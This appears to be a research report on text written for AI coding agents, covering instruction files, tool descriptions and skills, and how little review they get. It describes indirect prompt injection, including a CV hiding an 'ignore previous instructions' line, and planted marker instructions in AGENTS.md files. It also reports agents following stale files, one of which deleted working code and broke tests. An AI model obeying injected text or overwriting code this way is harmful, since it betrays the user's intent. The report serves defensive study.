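# Oversight gaps in text written mainly for machine readers

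## What machine-facing text is and how it reaches a model

Machine-facing text is written mainly for AI models, even if people can open it. Companies write it into their products, programmers keep it beside their code, and website owners publish it next to their ordinary pages. Nearly all of it is in plain language. It matters because AI models now edit files and run programs, and a sentence in it can change what they do without the person who asked for the work ever seeing that sentence.

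### Models, agents and the context window

A model's context window is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. Apart from what the model learned in training, nothing outside the window can affect that output. Software splits text into short pieces called tokens, and the window can hold only a limited number of them. The limit is 1 million tokens for recent Claude models from the AI company Anthropic.

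An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools such as a file editor, a browser or a command line. The agent software, which developers also call a "harness", assembles the model's context, runs the tools and asks the user for approval. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Each new prompt begins with the previous one unchanged, so the model receives any line from the first prompt again at every later step, and one request can involve hundreds of steps.

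### The main kinds of text

The system prompt consists of instructions that the company behind a product places before the conversation.

Instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contain directions for coding agents on how to work in a project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects. The median file was 818 words long.

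A model reads a tool's description to learn what the tool does and when to use it. Many descriptions come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. The draft MCP specification calls the description "human-readable", although it also says the model is meant to discover and call tools by itself.

A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads the full SKILL.md when the model judges the skill relevant, and opens other files in the folder as needed.

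An llms.txt file gives language models a short guide to a website's pages. Howard (2024) proposed the format in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, and thousands of sites now publish these files. The older robots.txt file lists what access a site's operators consider acceptable for automated visitors, whereas an agent uses llms.txt to find information while helping someone.

### One small request, followed through

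Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with representative token counts. The session begins when a programmer types, "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh", which means that people are being logged out when they should not be. The table follows the session until the agent first edits a file.

| What the model receives | Tokens | Who wrote it | What the terminal shows | How it arrives |
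|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | The agent's maker | Nothing | Instruction |
| Names of MCP tools | 120 | Whoever runs each server | Nothing | Information about tools; the full descriptions, loaded later, can include directions |
| Skill descriptions | 450 | Each skill's author | Nothing | Information, until the agent loads the skill and its text becomes instructions |
| User-level CLAUDE.md | 320 | The programmer | Nothing | Instruction |
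| Project CLAUDE.md | 1,800 | The project's team | Nothing | Instruction |
| The request | 45 | The programmer | All of it | Instruction |
| Four code files and a search result | 7,500 | Anyone who contributed code | One line for each | Information |
| Two rule files tied to certain folders or file types | 670 | The project's team | One line for each | Instruction |

The software also adds 680 tokens of the model's notes from earlier sessions and 280 tokens about the computer it is running on, and displays neither. In total, the model receives about 16,000 tokens before it changes anything. The terminal displays only 45 of them in full, all written by the programmer.

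The programmer can read most of the remaining text. They can open either CLAUDE.md file, and the /context command lists what has loaded. The exception is the system prompt; Anthropic's description of it ends with "You never see it." To read the rest, the programmer has to go looking for it during a job they gave to an agent to avoid that kind of checking.

The order and wording of delivery also matter. Anthropic delivers the CLAUDE.md files as a user message right after the system prompt. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the preamble that Claude Code puts before them, which includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI also delivers its instruction files as a user message, but without that emphasis. Every item in a Codex prompt has a role that sets its weight, and Bolin gives the order as system, developer,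 user, assistant. The project's AGENTS.md file and the programmer's typed request both have the role "user", so a line that a colleague added to the file months ago has the same formal standing as a request the programmer has just typed.

The project's code reaches the model only as the output of a file-reading tool, and developers train models to rank tool output below instructions. Xu and Wu found that agents mostly followed the instruction file even where the existing code contradicted it.

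These files guide the model but don't bind it as a software setting would. Anthropic calls them "context, not enforced configuration" and advises anyone who must block an action to do so in the agent software, which enforces the block whatever the model decides. An employer can also add a central CLAUDE.md that loads before the others and that developers cannot exclude file by file, but the model may not follow this file either.

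Later in the same session, the programmer asks for a helper agent to research a second problem. The model itself writes the helper's 120-token task, which the terminal does not show. The helper starts work with its own copy of the project's CLAUDE.md.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that makes a model follow instructions its user did not give or approve. The term dates from 2022, when most of the discussion concerned people typing hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker has no access to the system. They planted instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve, and called the technique indirect prompt injection. The applications they described blurred the line between data and instructions. Microsoft's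 Bing Chat, for example, could at the time read the web page open in the user's browser, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also described routes through email, imported code, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a simple example. A recruiter's system uses a model to score each CV against a list of requirements. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction from the recruiter.

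Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to fix with parameterised queries. These send the command and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. Language models have no such separation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains that system instructions, the user's words, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning all reach the model as one continuous stream of tokens. Tags mark the role of each part of the stream, but the model has to interpret them. It can mistake a web page for a user's instruction, or recognise the page as a page and follow its instructions anyway, and the output alone does not show which happened.

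Developers respond by training models to rank their sources in an instruction hierarchy. David C thinks this hierarchy is imposed on a technology that makes no such distinction internally, and that it is quite possible nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate injection attacks on databases. This argument is based on how models work rather than on measurements, and it does not rule out that training could make attacks much rarer.

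Even a perfect ranking would leave a problem for the texts in the table above, because several of them are supposed to rank high. As far as the model can tell from its location, a hostile or incorrect sentence in a project's CLAUDE.md is a real instruction, whereas a hostile sentence on a web page has to be mistaken for one.

### Neither code nor documentation

Software teams already handle a lot of code, which controls machines, and a lot of documentation, which explains things. Errors in code come to light in different ways from errors in documentation.

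*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes instruction files as "executable policy written in natural language" and points out that they escape the automated checks applied to code. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and tests fail when the code does the wrong thing. When someone changes a rule in AGENTS.md, no comparable test shows whether the rule is true, necessary, current or safe, so review is the only check on its quality.

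A format check can catch little in a tool description. One of the sample tools in Bolin's article, "get-forecast", requires a latitude and a longitude, but its description is "Get weather alerts for a US state", which looks as if it belongs to a different tool. The mismatch is harmless, and the tool definition is still valid because the description field accepts any text.

Recent versions of Claude Code can audit instruction files on request. The model looks for contradictions, references to missing files and advice written for older models, then proposes edits. It can find a command that no longer exists more easily than it can decide whether a team should have a given rule.

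No compiler checks documentation either, but people read it, and a new colleague who follows a wrong paragraph tends to notice and ask somebody. Zarzycki observes that human contributors learn a project's norms through review, whereas agents often start without that history, so projects write the norms down for them. On average, 52.6% of the statements they write are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers. Of the statements that direct the agent to do or avoid something, 74.0% come without a reason, which makes it hard for a later reader to judge whether the rule still makes sense. Xu and Wu add that many lines are descriptions phrased as commands. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" describes the code as it was when the line was written, but still reads as an instruction after the code has changed.

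Machine-facing text has as direct an effect as code, but it gets less checking than code or documentation normally does. The agent acts on it with whatever access the session already has, which on a programmer's machine may include files, the network and stored passwords.

### Four questions

Machine-facing text falls into the oversight gap when it changes what a model does and nobody can give a good answer to at least one of these questions.

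1. Who wrote the text? The session above involves the agent's maker, the programmer, the team, the operators of tool servers and the authors of skills. Sometimes the author is a program. About a third of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census show a trace of a generator, a tool that inserts its own text, wording shared with other projects, or creation in a change marked as AI-made.

2. Who saw all of it before use? Opening the file may not settle this. Claude Code pulls in other files that a CLAUDE.md refers to, which can refer to further files up to four steps away, and it removes certain comments meant for human maintainers. Codex, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, joins files from several folders and stops adding them at a combined size of 32 KiB by default. The text on disk and the text before the model can therefore differ in both directions. With skills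 the difficulty comes earlier: Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, found that almost none of what a skill can bring into play is visible when a user installs it.

3. Who is told when it changes? An MCP server may alter its list of tools over time, and the specification recommends that it notify agent software that has subscribed to such changes. Whether a person hears of it depends on the software. Claude Code asks for approval before a shared project's instruction files can draw in text from outside the project folder, and it asks once per project.

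4. Who can tell afterwards that it shaped the result? Codex keeps logs from which a person can establish which instruction files it loaded, and Claude Code's /context command answers the same question during a session. Both establish that a text was present. Neither establishes that it made a difference, and the edited code bears no mark of the sentence that led to it. Xu and Wu could attribute behaviour to a single sentence because they ran the same tasks with and without it, 320 runs in all, which is not something a programmer will do after fixing a login bug.

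## Instruction files in code repositories

Instruction files are the easiest kind of machine-facing text to study because open-source projects publish them with their code. A project's repository, which stores its files, also keeps a history of commits, or saved changes. Researchers can read the instructions in a file and check when someone last changed it. Occasionally they can also tell that a program wrote the file.

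### What projects write

Zarzycki took the census of popular projects on October 16, 2026. It covers public GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users), a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of the 22,854 repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. The share rose from 23.2% in the least popular tier to 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars. By language, it ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

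Where a project had both files, Zarzycki treated them as one set of instructions. The median set is 818 words long, and a tenth of the sets exceed 3,010 words. Almost all sets (98.2%) contain at least one rule. Most of the rules concern code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. For example, about half of the repositories require the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Most sets give at least one reason, but 74.0% of directives come without one, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence.

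Zarzycki estimated these percentages from labels assigned by language models. A small Claude model split the files into 341,852 statements, and a larger one classified the statements from 992 sampled repositories. The two strongest models agreed closely. Zarzycki also classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers. The human and model labels matched in 82–83% of cases on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but in only 43–50% on its subject area. Zarzycki concludes that agreement among models offers limited assurance that a person would read the text the same way. The finding that rules make up about half of an average set is therefore more reliable than any figure on the rules' subject areas. The 74.0% figure depends on the models' judgement of what counts as a reason.

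*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an earlier baseline. It covers 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories where coding agents were already contributing. The median file had 335.5 words for Codex, 485 for Claude Code and 535 for GitHub Copilot. The larger figure in Zarzycki's census does not prove that files have grown, because Zarzycki combined files and looked at more popular projects.

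The 2025 study found test procedures in 75.9% of files and implementation details in 70.8%, but security in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. A typical file would give an agent the command that runs the tests but no guidance on, say, keeping passwords out of the code. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also lists security among the underrepresented subjects in 3,387 files.

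The files are also hard for people to read. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues measured a median of 42 for Claude Code's files and 51 for Codex's on a standard readability scale where 60 to 70 counts as plain English. The scale is based only on sentence and word length, so it is a crude guide to text full of commands and file names.

### Who or what wrote the text

A third of instruction sets show traces of reuse or of a program's help, and these traces take several forms. The most common one in the files' text comes from a command called /init, which tells the agent to survey a project and draft the file. Zarzycki matched 15.8% of the sets to such a command, and 11.5% still open with the line that Claude Code's version writes. These shares probably understate the use of other products' commands, because Codex's leaves only a recognisable set of headings and some tools leave nothing to recognise.

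In 93 sets (1.6%), a development tool had inserted its own text. The most frequent source is Next.js, a framework for building websites. Its development server, which programmers run to preview a site, adds to the file a warning that the framework's interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. The warning is sensible, but the framework's makers wrote it, and it enters the project when a programmer starts the server. Another 3.4% of the sets share at least one paragraph word for word with the files of two or more other owners.

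Agents also edit the files that instruct them. Coding agents often sign their commits, and such signatures appear in 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched these files and in the first commit of 17.7% of the sets. A signature does not show which sentences the agent wrote, and a missing signature does not rule out an agent's involvement, because some products don't add one by default.

Among instruction files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. But among files with rules on descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting, 5.7% require disclosure of AI use and 1.9% prohibit it. A count of AI-written text that relies on AI credits will therefore miss text in projects that ban them.

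### How a file goes out of date

Even without an attacker, an instruction file can become inaccurate when the code changes and the file is not updated. This is one form of drift, a change in machine-facing text, or in what it refers to, after someone approved the text.

Xu and Wu found examples in large, busy projects. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces. For the next 13 days, a skill file still directed agents to treat the dashboard as React 18 and to skip React 19 patterns. In OpenAI's repository for Codex CLI, somebody deleted a document, but for 24 days an AGENTS.md file still directed agents to keep it up to date. Maintainers later corrected both files.

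Estimates of how often people update these files vary widely. The lowest comes from Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. They surveyed 441 private repositories at 27 companies and followed the histories of the 196 that had adopted AI configuration. Teams had committed 73.8% of the configuration files once and never changed them. That count includes settings files, saved commands and agent definitions as well as instruction files. It also covers only about 14 months, so some files may have been too new to need changing.

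In the census, by contrast, 81.8% of instruction sets had at least one edit after creation. Much of the difference may be because its projects are popular and active, which gives people more occasions to edit the file. Shanto and colleagues report a result in between, with a single recorded modification for 40.4% of the files they analysed. Their records come from a dataset of pull requests submitted by AI agents, which may miss edits that people made directly.

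Even a frequently edited file can be wrong. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the files change mainly through small additions, with few deletions. A team can add a line every week and still leave an obsolete one in place, especially if nobody recorded why it was there.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for obsolete lines directly. They used an existing tool that checks whether a project's documentation matches its code. For each instruction file, the tool lists the words that look like names of functions, files or other parts of the program. It searches for each name in the current code and in the code as it was when the team first committed the instruction file. The tool counts a reference as stale if the name appears only in the older code.

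The tool flagged at least one stale reference in 82 of 356 public repositories (23.0%). It flagged only 230 of 18,048 individual references (1.27%), with a median of one per affected repository. One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were actually stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The method also misses references added after the first commit. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as evidence that such checks are feasible rather than as a precise rate. A search for missing names also can't test a convention that names no part of the code, such as how to store amounts of money.

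Files can also contradict each other. Dawarich, an open-source application that records a user's location history, has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. AGENTS.md has agents check the formatting of JavaScript code with the program Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome instead. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from files in the same repository and judged that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. Some of these differences may be deliberate. Of the 2,388 census repositories with both files, 1,722 avoid the problem by making one file point to the other, but 598 keep separate content in each.

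### What agents do with an outdated file

A stale file would do little harm if agents noticed the mismatch and followed the code. Xu and Wu tested whether they do.

In their main example, a team's Python programs used to report progress with print, a command that puts text on the screen. The team switches to logging, which can also record when a message occurred and how serious it is. Every existing module now uses logging, but CLAUDE.md still contains an instruction to use print. A programmer then requests a new feature without mentioning messages.

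Claude Code gives the model the outdated line in CLAUDE.md as an instruction. When the model opens an existing module, it receives the module's logging commands as tool output. The model writes the new feature with print, and its final reply ends with a remark that CLAUDE.md and the other modules differ on how to report progress. The feature works, so the tests pass. The project now has two ways of reporting progress, and the only warning is that remark, which the programmer may not read closely.

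For the experiment, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a feature request. Each feature involved four or five choices between two conventions, such as print or logging. The existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the two conventions were swapped in some projects, so a model's preference for logging, for example, would not distort the result.

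Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice as it stood and twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. When a project's documentation and code disagree, the sentence directs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to report each inconsistency in its final reply.

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices (649 of 720) matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. The rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%.

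| Result | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

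Claude Code's reports show that it had noticed the conflict. In one reply, it complained that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the working code were at fault. It followed the file less than half the time only on choices about how to handle money and how to handle configuration. In an earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, which Xu and Wu cite, a stale rule led agents to calculate amounts of money in floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

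Codex CLI mentioned the conflict less often and did more damage. In 60 of its 80 runs without the sentence, it followed the file and did not mention the conflict. In the other 20, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, AGENTS.md specified plain text constants where the code used a list of options called Column. Codex CLI replaced the list, which broke the original tests that depended on it.

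Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites. Xu and Wu attribute both results to developers training models to rank instructions above tool output. In their account, an outdated line prevails over the code because it counts as an instruction, and the added sentence can override that line for the same reason. The emphatic preamble that Claude Code puts before CLAUDE.md isn't needed for an outdated line to prevail, since Codex CLI followed the file more often without one.

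The sentence has a drawback that the experiment could not measure, because it arises in a situation that none of the 40 projects was in. A team sometimes writes a new rule before converting its old code, so the file is right and the code is out of date. An agent that always follows the code would presumably keep copying the convention the team wanted to abandon. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is useful in either case, because the report goes to a person who may know which is current.

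### Whether the files help at all

Following an instruction file is useful only if the file improves the work. Researchers disagree about whether these files do, partly because they have measured different things.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files helped agents solve more programming tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written an instruction file, and added 300 from SWE-bench, an established benchmark based on popular repositories without such files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks without a file and with one the agent had generated. For the 138 new tasks, they also used the developers' file. A run succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

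Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised costs by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

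Possible reasons appear in the records of the runs. Agents followed the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which cost more money but did not help them solve many more tasks. Most generated files contain an overview of the project's folders, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files for now and to write down only requirements that the README doesn't already cover.

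Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that Codex finished tasks faster when it had the project's AGENTS.md. They had it recreate 124 small, accepted pull requests from 10 repositories, each with and without the file. With the file, median running time fell 28.64%, from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell 16.58%. Median total token use, which includes everything the model read, hardly changed. They inspected 50 tasks to check that Codex had made a real attempt, but did not measure whether its code was correct.

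An agent can finish sooner without succeeding more often, so these two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. They still differ somewhat on effort. With closely related OpenAI models, Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files led to more reasoning and higher cost, while Lulla and colleagues found that they led to less output. Lulla and colleagues limited their pull requests to 100 changed lines and chose only instruction files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. Either choice might make the files look more helpful.

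*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories, 15 of which both agents attempted. The agents received no instructions, the full AGENTS.md, or a set of topic files that they could open when needed. Across 288 evaluated runs, Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without instructions and 55.6% with either form of instructions. Codex solved 58.8% without instructions, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the topic files. None of the differences was significant.

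The study had so few tasks that it could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. The failed attempts are more informative. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. An instruction file full of project conventions would not have supplied the better design.

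Khatri also noticed that tasks on the borderline for one agent were often trivial or hopeless for the other, and suggested this as a reason single-agent studies disagree. This explanation fits the earlier dispute poorly. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex and Qwen Code as well as Claude-family agents, although Khatri describes their study as one of Claude-family agents, and Lulla and colleagues did not score correctness.

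An instruction file can help an agent without raising its success rate, as in one of Khatri's three repositories. The AGENTS.md there warns that the complete test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent would otherwise learn by running it. With the full file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 24% sooner. However, the comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex did not speed up.

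The best evidence for the files comes from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who studied open-source repositories before and after they began to accept work from coding agents, and compared them with similar repositories that had not. They focused on projects where an agent was the first AI tool in use. A standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 52.7% in projects without committed AI configuration and by 26.7% in those with it. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 24.1% and 14.0%, respectively. Both groups also produced more commits.

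This is the only study of the group that examines the quality of a whole codebase, but it cannot show that the files caused the difference. Teams that write instruction files may be more disciplined in other ways, and the projects with these files were already more popular. The researchers classified each project by what it contained in November 2025, so some teams may have added their files after the agents arrived. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

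The controlled trials all used older models than the stale-file experiment did, so their exact figures may no longer hold. They don't support the idea that a longer file makes an agent better at programming. They show that a file can determine which programs an agent runs and how much it spends without changing its success rate. A team that checks only whether tests pass could miss those effects.

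Some projects already keep their files short. OpenStack's *Agentic Coding*, guidance from an open-source cloud computing project, limits AGENTS.md to information that agents would struggle to find elsewhere and that is likely to prevent a mistake. It warns against summaries that may stop matching the documents they summarise. When the file approaches 100 lines, contributors must cut material before adding more.

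### Markers for contributions nobody read

In 2026 two Linux projects used the gap between what agents read and what people read. Open-source maintainers receive pull requests that an agent wrote and the sender never checked. Such a request may take two minutes to produce, but the maintainers then have to review it and support the code afterward.

NetworkManager, which handles network connections on many Linux computers, added a line to its AGENTS.md that requires bots to include the marker word "biblioklept" whenever they write a commit message, a description of a proposed change or a reply to a reviewer. The word means a book thief and would not normally appear in a discussion of networking software. The project's automated checks search each submission for it. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) attributes the line to the maintainer Josephine Pfeiffer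 and cites the news site Phoronix and the projects' own files.

systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, took a different approach. An earlier release of its *AGENTS.md* already required contributors to disclose AI tools in their commit messages and called for thorough human review of all AI output. According to Churchill, release 262-rc2 added a rule for agents that change source code. They must put a note at the top of the project's README: "Remove this line to confirm you've reviewed this PR before submitting." If the note is still there when the pull request arrives, the sender probably did not look at the changes.

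Both markers work only if the agent loads the file and follows it. A missing marker doesn't show that a person read the contribution. A sender can delete the README note without looking at anything else, and an agent can delete it if asked. Churchill gives no figures for how many unread contributions the markers have caught.

From the sender's side, the markers also look much like prompt injection. The sender's agent acts against the sender's wishes by following an instruction that the sender did not write and probably never saw. The maintainers are entitled to set rules for their own project, and the result is harmless. But an agent that inserts an odd word because of an instruction in a stranger's AGENTS.md may also follow a hostile instruction in the same file, including one written in characters invisible to human readers. Churchill therefore recommends treating the instruction files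 of other people's repositories as untrusted input, and enforcing an agent's permissions in software that no file can change.

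## How changes to instruction files are reviewed

An open-source project's only good chance to catch a bad line in an instruction file is usually when someone proposes it in a pull request. Once a maintainer accepts the line, agents follow it, often even where the code contradicts it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, by three researchers at Peking University, examines the comments that people and AI reviewers leave at this stage. It covers 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 repositories. In 792 of the pull requests, at least one comment contained a real judgement about the instruction file.

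### The sample and the coding

The researchers began with the April 2026 snapshot of World of Code, an archive of public software histories, and found about 460,000 commits that touched files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .cursorrules and SKILL.md. They traced these commits to pull requests on GitHub and kept the ones in repositories with more than 100 stars, which left 3,765 candidates. They then dropped any pull request they could not reconstruct as reviewers had seen it, and any without a review comment from someone other than its author. The remaining pull requests date from February 2021 to April 2026 and come mostly from established projects. The median repository has 1,426 stars, 56 contributors and about five years of history.

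An automatic classifier labelled each commenting account as a person, an AI reviewer or another automated tool. Its labels matched the researchers' hand labels for 95.3% of a sample of 300 accounts.

The researchers next had to decide which comments were relevant, meaning that they addressed the changed instruction file and not something else in the pull request. Fixed rules settled this for 91.8% of the 23,651 outside comments. For example, a remark attached to a line of the instruction file counts as relevant. People judged the rest, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.63. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.)

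A relevant comment is substantive if it makes at least one real judgement about the change. "Looks good to me" does not qualify, and neither does a summary of the file's contents. Two researchers coded almost all of this material separately, without seeing whether a person or an AI had written each comment, and reached a kappa of 0.918. They agreed less on what kind of concern a comment raised (0.72 on average), so the counts of substantive comments are more reliable than the breakdown by subject.

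### From 2,870 pull requests to 792

Every pull request in the sample had an outside comment, but 721 had no effective review. After excluding notices from bots that had skipped or failed the review, the researchers found no comments on these from a person or an AI reviewer. Another 949 had comments, but none about the instruction file. The remaining 1,200 had at least one comment about the file. In 408 of those, reviewers only approved or described it, while the other 792 had a substantive comment.

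The study's main finding is that 71.9% of changes received no substantive review. Its counts, 2,078 of 2,870, come to 72.4%. The difference is too small to matter, but the counts are better to quote.

The outcome depends heavily on who commented:

| Who commented | Pull requests | With a relevant comment | With a substantive comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, apart from bot notices | 717 | 0 | 0 |
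| People only | 882 | 411 | 242 |
| AI reviewers only | 484 | 337 | 194 |
| People and AI reviewers | 530 | 446 | 353 |
| Other automated tools only | 257 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 2,870 | 1,200 | 792 |

Reviewers mentioned the instruction file less than half the time when only people commented, and 70% of the time when only AI reviewers did, probably because many AI reviewers routinely go through every changed file. But 39.5% of the AI reviewers' comments on instruction files were summaries that didn't assess the change. Similarly, 18.9% of people's comments were approvals with nothing added.

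The table also shows that around 250 of the 949 pull requests had comments only from automated tools other than AI reviewers. In the remaining 700 or so, a person or an AI reviewer commented but said nothing about the instructions.

In 194 of the 792 pull requests, the only reviewers were AI systems. The researchers later checked the concerns that people had raised and found valid ones in 468 pull requests. By that measure, a person raised a valid concern about the instruction file in roughly one in six pull requests.

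None of these figures measures how often somebody read the file. A maintainer who reads forty lines carefully, agrees with them and approves the change looks the same in the data as one who never opened the file. The rules also automatically count a bare approval only if the pull request contains nothing but instruction files, so a maintainer who read a mixed pull request in full and simply approved it may be among the 949.

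Because of how the sample was selected, however, the share of changes that get no substantive comment is very probably higher than 72.4% across all instruction files. The sample excludes pull requests that drew no outside comment and changes committed directly without a pull request. It also excludes projects with 100 stars or fewer, where the researchers expect less review. The share of changes that nobody reads is unknown.

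Ordinary code doesn't always get much discussion either. The researchers cite earlier studies in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments and 18% had only an approval. Those studies used a different sample and a looser test, so they can't show whether reviewers neglect instruction files more than code.

### Large pull requests and new text

Of the pull requests that changed an instruction file, 1,979 (69.0%) also changed at least one file of another kind. These pull requests changed a median of four such files, and about two-thirds of them included code. The largest pull request in the sample changed 1.34 million lines.

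When a pull request changes both code and an AGENTS.md file, reviewers have reason to look at the code first, because it may break something immediately and the discussion is usually about the feature it adds. An error in AGENTS.md takes effect later, in other people's sessions on unrelated tasks. The 949 pull requests fit this explanation, but the study doesn't compare review rates for mixed and stand-alone changes, so it can't show how much of the lack of discussion about instruction files comes from mixing.

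In 1,925 pull requests (67.1%), the author only added instruction text. When someone edits an existing rule, the reviewer can compare the new line with the old one and ask why it changed, but new text has no earlier version to compare. The reviewer has to check whether each sentence is true and whether an agent needs it, and also notice what the author left out. This is a lot of work for a whole new file, and it is harder if a program wrote the file, because the person who submitted it may not know why a given line is there.

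The researchers found explicit signs of AI involvement in 963 pull requests, about a third. The signs include a coding tool's signature, a bot account or the author's admission. Undisclosed use would raise the number. Of the 2,675 pull requests for which they could match authorship with reviewers, 148 were written with AI involvement and reviewed only by AI.

### What reviewers object to

The researchers sorted the substantive comments into 16 kinds of concern. The percentages below are shares of all relevant comments from each type of reviewer (2,687 from people and 2,042 from AI). They do not total 100 because many comments raise no concern and a few raise two.

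| Concern | What the reviewer questions | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and formatting | Spelling, grammar, layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Executability | A command, path or link that will not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Consistency | A conflict with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Factual accuracy | A wrong statement about the project or its tools | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Stale content | Something that used to be true | 2.8% | 0.2% |
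| Fabricated content | A file, command or practice that never existed | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Conciseness | Repetition or wordiness | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | A rule too vague to act on | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Completeness | A missing rule, command or example | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Discoverability | Whether the agent will load the text at the right time | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Wrong mechanism | A rule that an automated check should enforce instead | 0.8% | 0.1% |
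| Security | Exposed secrets, excessive permissions, prompt injection | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Placement | Good text in the wrong file or folder | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Audience | Text meant for a maintainer and not for an agent | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Triviality | A line with no practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Overreach | Whether the rule should exist at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |

Several of these concerns have no real counterpart in ordinary code review. In PrivateBin, a program for sharing encrypted notes, a proposed instruction file referred to a directory called "public". A maintainer said the repository had no such directory and guessed that the author's tool had picked it up from the project's security advice. In LangChain, a library for building AI applications, a reviewer objected to style rules because an existing program already enforced them: "let's avoid using copilot as a replacement for a linter".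 A reviewer of a file for Quarkus, a framework for Java programs, questioned one of its rules: "are we certain we want AIs to be using onlyIf?"

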